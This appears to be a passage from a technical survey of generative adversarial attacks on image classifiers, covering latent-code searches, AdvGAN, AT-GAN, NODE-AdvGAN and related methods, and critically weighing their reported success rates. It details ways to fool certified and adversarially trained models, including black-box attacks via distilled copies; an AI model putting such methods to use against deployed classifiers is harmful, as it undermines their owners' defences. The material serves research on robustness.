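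The image $x$ must lie within the perturbation budget $\epsilon$ of a test image $x'$ that the model labels correctly. People must give both images the same label, and the model must get $x$ wrong. *Unrestricted* adversarial examples only have to be realistic and misclassified:

$$\mathcal{A}_u = \{x\in\mathcal{O} \mid o(x)\neq f(x)\}.$$

Every perturbation-based example is also an unrestricted one, so $\mathcal{A}_p\subset\mathcal{A}_u$.

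The set $\mathcal{A}_u$ of unrestricted adversarial examples includes images that a classifier gets wrong without any attack. For example, a sloppy 4 in the test set belongs to $\mathcal{A}_u$ if the classifier labels it a 9. The natural baseline attack is therefore to draw random images from the generator until the classifier mislabels one.

### A loss with three parts

The attack uses an auxiliary-classifier GAN, whose generator $g$ takes a class label $y$ along with the code $z$. With an ideal generator, every code would give a realistic image of the requested class, and the attacker would only have to find codes for which $f(g(z,y))\neq y$. Song and colleagues look for them by adjusting the code to minimise a sum of three parts, the second and third of which are multiplied by weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. The first part is

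$$\mathcal{L}_0=-\log f(y_{\text{target}}\mid g(z,y_{\text{source}})).$$

It is small when the target model confidently gives the image the attacker's chosen wrong label. For an untargeted attack, the most probable wrong label replaces $y_{\text{target}}$.

The second part keeps the code near its random starting point $z^0$:

$$\mathcal{L}_1=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\max\{|z_i-z_i^0|-\epsilon,\,0\}.$$

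Each of the $m$ numbers in the code can move by up to $\epsilon$ without penalty, and after that the penalty grows with the distance. This term is meant to make the images varied, because without it every search for a given class might end at the same image.

The third part asks for a second opinion on what the image shows:

$$\mathcal{L}_2=-\log c(y_{\text{source}}\mid g(z,y_{\text{source}})).$$

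Here $c$ is the auxiliary classifier trained with the GAN. It helps keep an image in its class only if it and the target model make different mistakes, as Song and colleagues hypothesize. The MNIST experiments all set $\lambda_2$ to zero, so only the label given to the generator and the pull towards $z^0$ kept each digit in its class.

A search draws a random code, takes 100 to 500 gradient steps, and generates the image. If the target model does not give the wrong label, the search starts again from a new code. The gradients pass through the target model, which makes this a white-box attack.

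A second version also adds a little noise to the generated image:

$$g(z,y)+\epsilon_{\text{attack}}\tanh(\tau).$$

The array $\tau$ has the same shape as the image, and the search adjusts it together with $z$. Because $\tanh$ stays between −1 and 1, no pixel value changes by more than $\epsilon_{\text{attack}}$. Replacing the generator with a lookup table of test images turns the method into essentially projected gradient descent.

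### A dispute over "unrestricted"

Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *AT-GAN*, use the word differently. Their method retrains the generator itself so that any random code gives an attack, and they call the results "non-constrained" adversarial examples. They present these as a wider set than the unrestricted ones, which they define as

$$\{G(z^*) \mid \exists z:\ \|z-z^*\|<\epsilon,\ f(G(z^*))\neq o(G(z^*))=f(G(z))=o(G(z))\}.$$

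Wang and colleagues restrict the set to misclassified images whose codes lie near the code of a correctly classified image of the same class. The definition by Song and colleagues has no such condition. Their search does keep codes close to a starting point, but only through a soft penalty in the loss, which they use to get varied images.

Under the original definition, the inclusion is reversed, because $\mathcal{A}_u$ contains every realistic, misclassified image from the retrained generator, as well as all the misclassified images that this generator cannot produce. Even under the new definition, the claimed order holds only if the retrained generator can produce every adversarial image that the original one can.

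Later papers have mostly kept the original meaning. *Synthesizing Unrestricted False Positive Adversarial Objects Using Generative Models* (Kotuliak, Schönborn and Dan, 2020) repeats the definition of $\mathcal{A}_u$ unchanged. So does *VENOM* (2025), which presents an attack that uses text-guided diffusion models.

### Digits against certified defences

The search stops only when an image fools the target model, so Song and colleagues measured success by whether people still saw the requested class. Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, labelled each image or rejected it as not belonging to any class, and the majority vote counted as the true label. In a test on real MNIST digits, 99.6% of the majority votes were correct.

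A success rate of 85% in these experiments means that 85% of the images that fooled the model were valid, not that 85% of searches succeeded. It also doesn't include how many restarts each image took.

The first targets were two MNIST classifiers with *certified defences*, one by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang and the other by Kolter and Wong. Training such a classifier produces a mathematical proof, for many individual digits, that no perturbation up to a certain size can change the answer. When each pixel value can change by at most 0.1, the proofs guarantee that no attack can succeed on more than 35.0% of digits for the first classifier and 5.8% for the second. Song and colleagues made 1,000 untargeted examples of each digit, without noise, for each classifier. These succeeded 86.6% of the time against the first and 88.8% against the second.

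Both results are consistent with the proofs. A certificate for a digit $x'$ guarantees the right answer for every image within 0.1 of $x'$, but the attack generates new digits that can lie anywhere. So each valid example must lie more than 0.1 away from every certified digit with the same true label. The percentages also measure different things. The 5.8% is an upper limit on the share of existing digits that anyone can attack, while the 88.8% is the share of new misclassified digits that people accepted.

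Song and colleagues state that the defences are not broken, because the threat is different. A reviewer of *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018) for NIPS, a major machine-learning conference, still found the comparison somewhat misleading. Pixel attacks can also get past these classifiers if they exceed the certified budget. Projected gradient descent had success rates of 86.0% and 83.5% with budgets of 0.31 and 0.2, though people found those altered digits easier to spot.

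### When the generator misses its class

The success rates varied greatly by digit. Against the two certified classifiers, 48.3% and 57.3% of the images requested as a 1 were valid. The next lowest rates were for 7, at 80.8% and 81.4%, and the highest were for 8, both over 96%. Without the 1s, the overall rates would be about 91% and 92%.

All of these images counted as fooling the classifier because it did not label them "1". But most people did not see a 1 in around half of them either, so those images are not adversarial examples of a 1. If the generator was supposed to produce a 1 but produced an image that looks like a 7, the classifier is right to label it "7".

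A likely reason is that a 1 is a single stroke, which leaves few ways to change it without drawing something else. The loss did little to prevent this because the term that checks the requested class had a weight of zero. If the image shows a different digit from the one requested, an experiment that takes the requested class as the true label can count a correct classification as a successful attack.

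Even a majority vote can hide some doubt. All five workers agreed on only about half of the images, with some variation between datasets.

Kotuliak and colleagues largely avoid the problem by choosing a different task. They attack detectors that find traffic signs in street scenes, using an existing GAN that draws company logos. They search for a logo that the detector reports as a traffic sign. Since the generator has only learned to draw logos, it is unlikely to draw a real sign by accident, so there is much less doubt about the true label.

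They also replace the penalty for leaving a starting point. During training, the generator received codes whose numbers came from a standard normal distribution, and codes that look unlike this tend to give unnatural images. For a code whose numbers have mean $\hat\mu$ and variance $\hat\sigma^2$, the new penalty is

$$\log\frac{1}{\hat\sigma}+\frac{\hat\sigma^2+\hat\mu^2}{2}-\frac12,$$

which is zero when the mean is 0 and the variance is 1. The code may then travel as far as it likes, as long as it still resembles a random draw. It is a loose check, because a very unusual code can have an ordinary mean and variance.

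### Adversarially trained models

Adversarial training has no proof of robustness, but it was the strongest practical defence at the time. Song and colleagues tested it with targeted attacks on MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CelebA (celebrity faces, which the classifier labelled female or male). They made 100 images for each pairing of a true label with a wrong one.

| Dataset | Projected gradient descent | Latent search | Latent search with noise | Noise limit |
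|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% | 0.3 |
| SVHN | 59.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% | 0.03 |
| CelebA | 20.5% | 91.1% | 86.7% | 0.03 |

The figures for projected gradient descent come from untargeted attacks with a small budget. They show how robust each model is to the attack it trained against, and cannot be fairly compared with the results of the latent search. The table does show that robustness to small pixel changes gave little protection against new images. Adding noise made no consistent difference.

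Wang and colleagues re-ran the latent search on four other MNIST networks. On three of them, the attack succeeded 74.2% to 82.0% of the time after ordinary training. Training on iterative attacks such as projected gradient descent raised the rates to between 80.7% and 87.8%. Two other kinds of adversarial training mostly helped a little, with rates of 65.0% to 75.6%. On the fourth network, all three kinds lowered the rate, from 67.7% to between 43.6% and 56.3%.

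The images transfer less well. Song and colleagues took the digits made against the adversarially trained MNIST model, discarded those that people had rejected, and gave the rest to other classifiers. An ordinary network with the same architecture still labelled 95.1% of the noise-free digits correctly, compared with 99.5% of real ones. The certified classifiers labelled 77.1% and 84.3% correctly.

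Adding noise lowered the accuracy of the Kolter and Wong classifier to 63.0% and that of the ordinary network to 78.3%. The noise could change a pixel value by up to 0.3, three times the certified budget, so part of the extra transfer may come from the noise alone. When Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment, between 20% and 24% of attacks made on one MNIST network succeeded on another.

### Do many small latent changes add up?

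Goodfellow and colleagues had explained pixel attacks as the sum of many tiny effects. Song and colleagues apply the same reasoning to latent codes. Suppose a classifier chooses between two classes by a score $s$, and the score of a generated image is roughly linear in the code:

$$s(g(z,y))\approx w_g^\top z+b_g.$$

If the attacker moves each number in the code by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the score, the total change is

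$$\epsilon\sum_{i=1}^m|w_{g,i}|=\epsilon\, m\,\bar w,$$

where $\bar w$ is the average size of the weights. Song and colleagues write this simply as $\epsilon m$, which treats the average weight as 1. They conclude that the change can be large enough to flip the answer because $m$ is much greater than 1.

This sum has far fewer terms than the one for pixels, perhaps 100 instead of 150,000. With $\epsilon=0.1$, the value in the MNIST experiments, and $m=100$, the score moves by $10\bar w$. To match the shift of about 10 in the pixel example, the average latent weight would have to be about 1, compared with 0.01 for pixels. That is plausible, since each latent number affects the whole image, but the size of $m$ alone does not establish it. The success rates do not establish it either, because the penalty on distance was soft and the search could go well beyond $\epsilon$.

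Linearity turns out not to be necessary. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume only that the codes come from a standard normal distribution. If no class takes up more than half of the latent space, then for any classifier at all, the share of codes within distance $\eta$ of a code with a different answer is at least

$$1-\sqrt{\pi/2}\;e^{-\eta^2/2}.$$

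For $\eta=2$ this is 83%, although a code of 100 numbers has a typical length of about 10. Linear boundaries in latent space are the most robust case, so a classifier with more complicated boundaries can only be easier to attack.

The theorem does not directly cover a generator that draws a single class, because an accurate classifier then gives the same answer almost everywhere. The inequality behind it still helps. Suppose the classifier gets a share $p$ of that class's images wrong. The share of codes that are wrong, or within $\eta$ of a wrong one, is then at least

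$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)+\eta\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With an error rate of only 1%, this gives 37% for $\eta=2$ and 75% for $\eta=3$. Spread evenly over 100 numbers, a step of length 3 changes each of them by 0.3. In high dimensions, even rare errors are close to most codes, which supports the conclusion of Song and colleagues without the linear approximation.

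Fawzi and colleagues also measured how far they had to move on CIFAR-10 before the classifier's answer changed for the most vulnerable quarter of images. Adversarial training increased this distance tenfold in pixel space, from 0.02% to 0.2% of an image's typical size. In latent space, it rose only from 0.30% to 0.36% of a code's typical length. This small increase in latent space fits the high success rates against adversarially trained models, though Fawzi and colleagues counted any change in the answer, including changes that people would agree with.

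The linear argument depends on the assumption that the generator gives a realistic image of the requested class for every code, so that any change in the classifier's answer must be a mistake. Without this assumption, the same arithmetic applies to people, because what a person sees in $g(z,y)$ also depends on $z$, and many small changes to $z$ could add up to a different digit. Fawzi and colleagues make a similar point about their own bound, which covers human vision as well as software.

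Song and colleagues make a separate argument for imperfect generators, based on the numbers of inputs and outputs. They prove that for a linear map with independent, bounded random weights, an upper limit on the average change per output rises with the number of inputs and falls with the number of outputs. A generator has few inputs and many outputs, while a classifier has many inputs and few outputs. Generators should therefore be more stable, so the classifier is more likely to be wrong when its answer differs from the requested class.

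They acknowledge making strong assumptions and having no proof for nonlinear networks. The weights of a trained network are not independent random numbers. The average change per pixel is also a poor guide to the true label, since one short stroke can turn a 1 into a 7. The argument can fail in practice, as shown by the results for the digit 1, where the generator was at fault in about half of the disagreements.

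### Searching without gradients

An attacker who can see only a model's output probabilities cannot use the gradient search. *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* replaces it with a population of 50 random codes for MNIST, or 100 for CIFAR-10. In each of 400 generations, the better codes exchange blocks of numbers and receive random changes. A fitness function decides which codes are better, and the study compares two. If $c_{(1)}$ and $c_{(2)}$ are the classifier's highest and second-highest probabilities, and $c_k$ is its probability for the requested class, they are

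$$f_1=1-c_{(1)},\qquad f_2=\big(1-(c_{(1)}-c_{(2)})\big)+(1-c_k).$$

The first rewards any image that the classifier labels with low confidence. The second rewards images for which the classifier gives its top two labels similar probabilities and the requested class a low probability.

The MNIST classifier had an accuracy of over 99%, and the CIFAR-10 classifier 94.4%. With $f_1$, the classifiers mislabeled 24% of all the digits and 58% of all the CIFAR-10 images generated during the search. With $f_2$, the rates were 35% and 75%. With $f_2$ and the same number of evaluations, the evolutionary search found 28% more attacks on MNIST and 36% more on CIFAR-10 than a local search that altered one code at a time.

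These rates are lower than the 85% of Song and colleagues, but the figures are not directly comparable because these rates are calculated over every image from every generation, including the random ones at the start and many close relatives of earlier successes. The rates are also averages over digits, and the results for individual digits vary widely. With $f_2$, about 72% of the images requested as a 3 were misclassified, but only about 1% of those requested as a 9.

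The paper states that people could correctly classify all of the generated images, 1.5 million of them for MNIST alone, but it describes no test with human judges. The fitness function gives some reason to doubt this claim. An even split between two wrong labels scores 2, the maximum for $f_2$, while an even split between the requested label and a wrong one scores 1.5, and a completely confident mistake scores only 1. The search therefore favours images for which the classifier's probabilities are split between labels, and people may find some of them ambiguous. Not all of the attacks are borderline, though, since the classifier gave a wrong label a probability above 0.9 for about a fifth of the misclassified 3s.

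In 2018, a NIPS reviewer asked whether attacks that generate images from scratch would work beyond small, simple images, and critics still raise the point. According to *VENOM*, GAN-based attacks produce poor images and have low success rates, especially on ImageNet. Huang and Tang (2025), in *ScoreAdv*, blame the poor images on unstable training and mode collapse. Both papers propose diffusion models instead, so both research teams have an interest in stressing these weaknesses.

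In *ATLAS-AL*, Gibson, Tomlin and Sastry (2026) returned to GANs and included ImageNet. Their method, ATLAS, tries to map the whole region of latent codes that fool a model, using 650 queries. It fits a statistical model that predicts, for any code, how strongly the target model favours the attacker's label over all others. Some queries test codes near the predicted boundary, and the rest test codes well inside the predicted region. As a baseline, they also tested random codes from the same generator. They used 20 pairs of requested and wrong labels for each target model.

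| Target model | Pairs with a success, ATLAS | Pairs with a success, random codes | Successful images per pair, ATLAS | Successful images per pair, random codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95% | 26% | 174 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95% | 60% | 72 | 5.2 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 100% | 85% | 203 | 10.9 |
| ImageNet | 85% | 60% | 86 | 18.9 |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained | 100% | 55% | 115 | 15.3 |

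Random codes did surprisingly well. Against the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, they produced at least one success for 85% of the pairs, which leaves little room for any search to improve the success rate per pair. The number of successful images is more informative, and ATLAS found between 5 and 145 times as many as random codes did. On all five models, an existing attack based on Bayesian optimisation needed fewer queries than ATLAS to reach a first success.

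Gibson and colleagues judged success only by the classifier's output and assumed that the requested class was the true label. That assumption seems reasonable for some of their ImageNet examples, such as stingrays in open water that the model labels as great white sharks, apparently because of the water. It is less convincing for the images that the model labels as goldfish, many of which combine the colours and flowing forms of a goldfish with shapes like petals or feathers. A person might not recognise the requested class in them.

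## Generators trained to attack in a single pass

A latent search has to start over for every image. An attacker with thousands of images to alter can instead do most of the work once, by training a generator that produces adversarial examples in a single pass.

For an image $x$ and a chosen wrong label $t$, an ordinary pixel attack looks for the noise $r$ that minimises $\ell_f(x+r,t)$ within the perturbation budget, where $\ell_f$ is the loss of the target model $f$. A one-pass generator replaces these separate searches with a single function $G_\theta$. Training adjusts its weights $\theta$ to minimise the average loss over many images:

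$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\ell_f(x+G_\theta(x),\,t)\big].$$

Training a generator once and reusing it for later attacks is called amortisation, because the computation used in training is spread over all of those attacks. Under the same limit on the noise, a generator cannot beat a perfect search, since the search could always find the noise that the generator produces.

### AdvGAN

AdvGAN, which Xiao and colleagues introduced in 2018, involves three networks. The generator $G$ takes a photograph $x$ and returns an array of noise $G(x)$ of the same size. The altered photograph $x+G(x)$ then goes to a discriminator $D$, which tries to tell it from unaltered ones, and to the target model $f$, whose weights stay fixed. The loss has three terms:

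$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}}.$$

The fooling term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}=\mathbb{E}_x\,\ell_f(x+G(x),t)$, is small when the target model gives the altered photographs the label $t$. The realism term is the usual GAN contest, with altered photographs in place of generated ones:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}=\mathbb{E}_x\log D(x)+\mathbb{E}_x\log\big(1-D(x+G(x))\big).$$

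The size term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}}=\mathbb{E}_x\max(0,\|G(x)\|_2-c)$, is zero until the noise exceeds a length $c$ and then grows with the excess. This penalty discourages larger noise but doesn't prevent it, so the attacker also has to clip the noise to the budget. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much realism and size matter relative to fooling.

In the experiments, the fooling term compares the scores that the target model gives to each class. With $x'=x+G(x)$, it is

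$$\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} f(x')_i-f(x')_t,\;0\Big),$$

which falls to zero as soon as $t$ has the highest score. From then on, only the realism and size terms still shape the noise for that image.

The procedure uses the target model only to compute the loss. After training, the attacker can discard $f$ and $D$ and keep the generator, which produces noise for a new photograph in one forward pass (1,000 photographs take under a hundredth of a second). The generator receives the photograph but not the label $t$, so with this loss the attacker needs a separate generator for each wrong label. If the owner of the target model retrains it, the attacker may have to retrain the generator.

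With this semi-white-box access, 99.3% of attacks succeeded against a Wide ResNet that classifies CIFAR-10 images. Xiao and colleagues also altered 100 photographs from an ImageNet-compatible set, targeting a random wrong label for each and limiting each perturbation to 0.01. All 100 fooled Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier.

### What the discriminator contributes

Xiao and colleagues tested simpler versions of the loss on MNIST, keeping the budget at 0.3. With only the fooling term and a plain penalty on the length of the noise, the success rate was 86.2%. Replacing the plain penalty with the hinge, which doesn't penalize small noise, raised the rate to 91.1%, and also adding the discriminator raised it to 98.3%.

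The last step is surprising because a discriminator adds a constraint on the generator, which should, if anything, make it harder to fool the target model. Xiao and colleagues suggest that their attacks may succeed so often because the images look closer to real ones. But the test measured only how often the attacks succeeded, so it does not show whether the discriminator makes the noise less noticeable, as intended.

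A later experiment suggests the opposite. Xie, Wu and He (2024), in *NODE-AdvGAN*, tried five values for each of the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier, using a modified generator but the same three-part loss. More weight on the fooling term made the attacks more successful, while the discriminator and the size penalty kept the altered images closer to the originals. In that setting, the discriminator somewhat reduced the attacks' success. The gain of seven percentage points on MNIST may therefore reflect steadier training on one simple dataset more than any general advantage of realistic noise.

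### Training against a copy of the target

An attacker without access to the target model's internals has no gradients with which to train the generator. Xiao and colleagues get around this with *distillation*, which means training a local network to imitate the target. In the static version, the attacker queries the black-box model $b$ with ordinary images and trains a copy $f$ to give the same outputs:

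$$\min_f\;\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathcal{H}\big(f(x),b(x)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the cross-entropy, a standard measure of disagreement between two sets of predictions. The attacker then trains AdvGAN against the copy and uses the result on the real target.

The weakness of this plan is that the copy has learned to agree with the target only on ordinary images. The generator looks for noise that makes the copy fail, and may find flaws that the target does not share. Dynamic distillation corrects the copy during training. Each round first updates the generator against the current copy. It then queries the target with the newly altered images and updates the copy on both kinds:

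$$\min_f\;\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathcal{H}\big(f(x),b(x)\big)+\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathcal{H}\big(f(x+G(x)),b(x+G(x))\big).$$

If noise fools the copy but not the target, the copy learns to resist it too, and the generator has to produce different noise.

| Target model | Static distillation | Dynamic distillation |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model A | 30.7% | 93.4% |
| MNIST, model B | 66.6% | 90.1% |
| MNIST, model C | 87.3% | 94.0% |
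| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 10.3% | 78.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 13.3% | 81.8% |

On CIFAR-10, static distillation was almost useless. A classifier that labelled images at random would give the attacker's chosen label 10% of the time. Results varied much more on MNIST, where static distillation worked well against model C and badly against model A, probably because the local copy had model C's architecture. An attacker who guesses the target's architecture correctly may therefore gain little from dynamic distillation.

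This black-box attack still depends on transfer to some extent, although Xiao and colleagues say it does not. The generator gets all its gradients from the copy, and its noise has to carry over to the target. The extra queries make this more likely by correcting the copy where the generator exploits it, but they require regular access to the target throughout training, though not afterwards.

### AT-GAN

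AdvGAN needs a photograph to alter. AT-GAN, the retrained generator of Wang and colleagues, needs only a class label and a random latent code.

The first stage trains an ordinary generator, $G_{\text{original}}$, to draw realistic images of a requested class $y$. It combines a Wasserstein GAN with an auxiliary classifier, and the target model plays no part. The second stage copies the weights into a new generator, $G_{\text{attack}}$, and continues training with a different loss:

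$$L=\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_z\big[\mathcal{H}\big(f(G_{\text{attack}}(z,y)),\,y_t\big)\big]+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_z\big\|G_{\text{original}}(z,y)+\rho-G_{\text{attack}}(z,y)\big\|_2.$$

The first term rewards images that the target model $f$ misclassifies as $y_t$. The second keeps each image close to the original generator's output for the same code, with a little random noise $\rho$ added to that output. On MNIST, $\alpha$ is 2 and $\beta$ is 1.

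The second stage uses no discriminator, so the realism of the result depends entirely on staying near the original generator's images. This makes AT-GAN more like a pixel attack than the term "non-constrained" suggests. It learns to perturb generated images instead of photographs, and a soft penalty, rather than a fixed budget, limits the perturbation. Wang and colleagues note that the loss resembles that of perturbation attacks when $\beta$ is very large.

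The AT-GAN paper compares AT-GAN with projected gradient descent and the latent search. It tests them on four networks for MNIST, four for Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and three for CelebA. Adversarial training here means training on attacks such as projected gradient descent. The average success rates were as follows:

| Dataset | Training of the target model | Projected gradient descent | Latent search | AT-GAN |
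|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ordinary | 98% | 75% | 99% |
| MNIST | adversarial | 33% | 74% | 94% |
| Fashion-MNIST | ordinary | 95% | 84% | 98% |
| Fashion-MNIST | adversarial | 31% | 82% | 92% |
| CelebA | ordinary | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| CelebA | adversarial | 11% | 87% | 99% |

AT-GAN clearly beats the latent search on MNIST but less consistently elsewhere. On two of the Fashion-MNIST networks trained on fast gradient sign method examples, the search scored 96.7% and 95.6%, while AT-GAN scored 92.7% and 88.9%. The comparison with projected gradient descent is unfair because only that attack had to keep its pixel changes within a fixed limit.

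All these rates depend on the assumption that the requested class is the true label, which was often false for the 1s that Song and colleagues generated. Wang and colleagues did not check this assumption with human judges, and they mark some AT-GAN images in their figures as unrealistic. The true success rates are therefore probably lower, by an unknown amount.

### Does AT-GAN stay close to the real data?

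Wang and colleagues claim that their adversarial images follow almost the same distribution as real ones. The argument has two steps. An ideally trained original generator reproduces the real data, so its distribution $p_g$ equals $p_{\text{data}}$. A theorem then states that if every image from the attacking generator lies within $\epsilon$ of its original, the attacking generator's distribution $p_a$ satisfies

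$$\mathrm{KL}(p_a\,\|\,p_g)\to 0\quad\text{as}\quad\epsilon\to 0.$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution departs from another. It is infinite if the first regularly produces images that the second cannot.

The proof is flawed because it relies on a lemma about distributions whose probability densities differ by less than $\epsilon$ at every point, while the loss controls the distance between images. If the original generator always produces a perfectly black background and the attacking one makes it brighter by a thousandth, each pair of images is nearly identical. But the divergence between the two distributions is infinite, however small the change in brightness is.

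A weaker claim holds, which is that the average distance between paired images is an upper limit on the Wasserstein distance, because both generators receive the same codes. The Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that the images of one distribution must move to turn it into the other. But $\epsilon$ cannot shrink to zero in a working attack, because if the two generators produced identical images, AT-GAN would fool the target model no more often than an ordinary generator does.

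The experimental evidence is a set of plots made with t-SNE, a method that arranges images on a plane so that similar ones lie together. Each plot mixes 5,000 real test images with 5,000 adversarial ones. With AT-GAN's images, the ten classes form separate clusters, as they do for real images alone, while with images from other attacks, the clusters blur together. The plots are some evidence that AT-GAN's digits usually show the requested class. They are weak evidence that the distributions match, because t-SNE mainly preserves which images are neighbours, and two quite different distributions can form equally tidy clusters.

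AT-GAN's images transfer moderately well between ordinary networks. Those made against one MNIST network fooled another 65.3% of the time, compared with 97.5% for projected gradient descent. Between two CelebA networks, AT-GAN did much better than projected gradient descent, with a rate of 63.7% compared with 18.3%. When the second network had been adversarially trained, AT-GAN's rates fell to between 15% and 32% across the three datasets.

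### Retraining with the discriminator

In *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019) proposed an alternative to AT-GAN that keeps the discriminator. They objected that AT-GAN's distance penalty keeps the generator's images close to those it produced before attack training, and that AT-GAN's evaluation assumes every image keeps its label. Their generator can produce any image that the discriminator still accepts.

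This freedom makes training harder. Dunn and colleagues measured the angle between the gradients that improve realism and fooling. Two random gradients would be almost perpendicular, with a cosine very near zero. In a GAN trained from scratch on both goals, the cosine drifted towards −1, so a step towards one goal was nearly a step away from the other. This conflict fits the CIFAR-10 results of Xie and colleagues better than AdvGAN's MNIST ablation.

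Training the GAN on realism alone before adding the fooling loss considerably reduced the conflict between the two losses. Dunn and colleagues combined the losses so that once an image did well enough on one, improving it further on that one changed the combined loss little. They also used the combined loss on only a random share of training steps and the ordinary GAN loss on the rest. Without this last measure, almost all the images soon fooled the classifier but looked noticeably unrealistic.

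They attacked Kolter and Wong's certified MNIST classifier, which Song and colleagues had also used, and asked people to label the images. In untargeted attacks, 80% of the images that fooled the classifier still showed the requested digit, compared with 88.8% for the latent search. The figure was only 66% for a generator without the attack training, so about a third of that generator's apparent successes were drawing errors.

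The method also works with large existing generators. Dunn and colleagues retrained BigGAN, which generates images of ImageNet classes, and within 40 gradient steps more than 99% of its images fooled the classifier in an untargeted attack. Targeted attacks were harder, typically taking about 100 steps before more than 10% of the images received the chosen label. By then the Inception Score, an automatic measure of image quality, had usually fallen from 70 to 12. At that quality, many images may no longer show the requested class, and the human check covered only digits.

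### NODE-AdvGAN

AdvGAN's generator produces its noise all at once, while gradient attacks such as projected gradient descent build it up in steps. Xie and colleagues combined the two ideas. Their generator treats the attack as a gradual change in an image $v$ over a short time $T$:

$$\frac{dv}{dt}=F_\theta(v,t),\qquad v(0)=x,\qquad v(T)=x_{\text{adv}}.$$

$F_\theta$ is a small network of six convolutional layers, and the whole arrangement is a neural ordinary differential equation, or NODE. A computer solves it approximately in $N$ steps,

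$$v_{k+1}=v_k+\frac{T}{N}\,F_\theta(v_k,t_k).$$

This generator resembles an iterative gradient attack, except that a trained network computes each step and the target model is no longer needed. Xie and colleagues used five steps, so one pass through the generator runs the same small network five times.

With perturbations limited to 15/255 on CIFAR-10, the new generator consistently beat the original AdvGAN on the models it trained against. The margin was small for VGG16 (97.5% against 97.1%) and large for DenseNet121 (87.1% against 74.7%). In targeted attacks on DenseNet121, the average success rate rose from 85.5% to 96.9%.

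Three iterative gradient attacks reached only 14.5% to 22.1% in the same targeted test, which is hard to believe. Whenever the generator succeeds, it proves that suitable noise exists within the budget, and a thorough gradient search with full access to the model should succeed in most of those cases too. Xie and colleagues suggest that targeted attacks are harder to optimise and that the classifier's training disrupted the gradients. Ten steps may also have been too few. The comparison with AdvGAN is more informative because the two methods differ only in the generator.

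A second version, NODE-AdvGAN-T, is designed for transfer. It clips the noise to 10/255 during training and 15/255 during the attack. Xie and colleagues argue that the tighter training limit makes the generator rely on features that matter to many models. A simpler explanation is that noise that already works at 10/255 fools a model by a wider margin when the limit rises. The table shows untargeted success rates on CIFAR-10 for noise made against VGG16. The momentum attack is an iterative gradient attack in which each step carries over part of the earlier ones.

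| Attack | VGG19 | ResNet18 | ResNet34 | DenseNet121 | DenseNet169 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum attack | 71.4% | 57.6% | 57.7% | 52.0% | 52.2% |
| AdvGAN | 92.6% | 46.3% | 45.6% | 34.7% | 35.7% |
| NODE-AdvGAN | 93.8% | 52.6% | 45.6% | 40.6% | 35.9% |
| NODE-AdvGAN-T | 95.6% | 77.0% | 71.2% | 65.9% | 62.5% |

Most of the improvement comes from the tighter training limit, which also improved the original AdvGAN. The new generator alone made little difference on three of the five models. It also transferred less well than the momentum attack to every model except VGG19, a close relative of VGG16. When the noise came from ResNet34 instead, AdvGAN already fooled the other models 81% to 88% of the time, and NODE-AdvGAN-T raised this only to between 87% and 89%.

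Xie and colleagues chose the limit of 10/255 by measuring transfer to VGG19, ResNet18 and DenseNet169, then reported results on the same three models. This is a flaw in the test, because a real attacker could not tune a generator on models that are supposed to be unseen. The other two columns, ResNet34 and DenseNet121, are a fairer test, and the gains there are just as large, at about 25 percentage points. But these two models are larger or smaller versions of ones used for tuning, so they are not entirely new.

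### Changing features instead of pixels

Shukla and Banerjee (2023), in *Generating Adversarial Attacks in the Latent Space*, wanted to do without a perturbation budget. Their generator is an encoder and a decoder. It compresses a photograph into a code and draws a new picture from it, and training is meant to change the code so that the picture looks the same but gets another label. The generator's loss is

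$$\gamma_1\,\mathcal{L}_{ce}\big(D(G(x)),\tau\big)+\gamma_2\,\|x-G(x)\|_1,$$

where $\tau$ is the chosen label and $\mathcal{L}_{ce}$ is the cross-entropy. Nothing in this loss refers to the code. It measures the change in pixels, with a soft penalty in place of a budget, so the difference from AdvGAN is smaller than the title suggests.

The reported success rates are high: 92.9% for targeted attacks on MNIST, 85.7% on CIFAR-10 and 98.9% on Stanford Dogs, a collection of photographs of 120 breeds. But the classifier $D$ that the generator fools is also the discriminator of the GAN, and its loss is

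$$\lambda_1\,\mathcal{L}_{ce}\big(D(x),y\big)+\lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}_{ce}\big(D(G(x)),\tau\big).$$

The second term trains the classifier to give generated pictures the wrong label, so the two networks cooperate. The classifier only has to recognise some trace that the generator leaves. This is more like planting a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker builds into a model during training, than attacking a model that someone else has trained.

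Joint training also made the classifier less accurate. In the targeted experiments, it labelled 71.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, compared with 93.7% for a network without this training. Its accuracy on Stanford Dogs was 20.3%, which Shukla and Banerjee suspect explains the attack's unusually high success rate on that dataset. Without tests on an independent classifier, these figures cannot be compared with those for AdvGAN or AT-GAN.

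### Aiming at unseen models

A generator that can fool models it never trained against would need neither the target's weights nor thousands of queries to it. In its review of the field, *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) describes recent attacks that try to do this by disrupting internal features that different architectures share, instead of pushing one model's final answer across its decision boundary.

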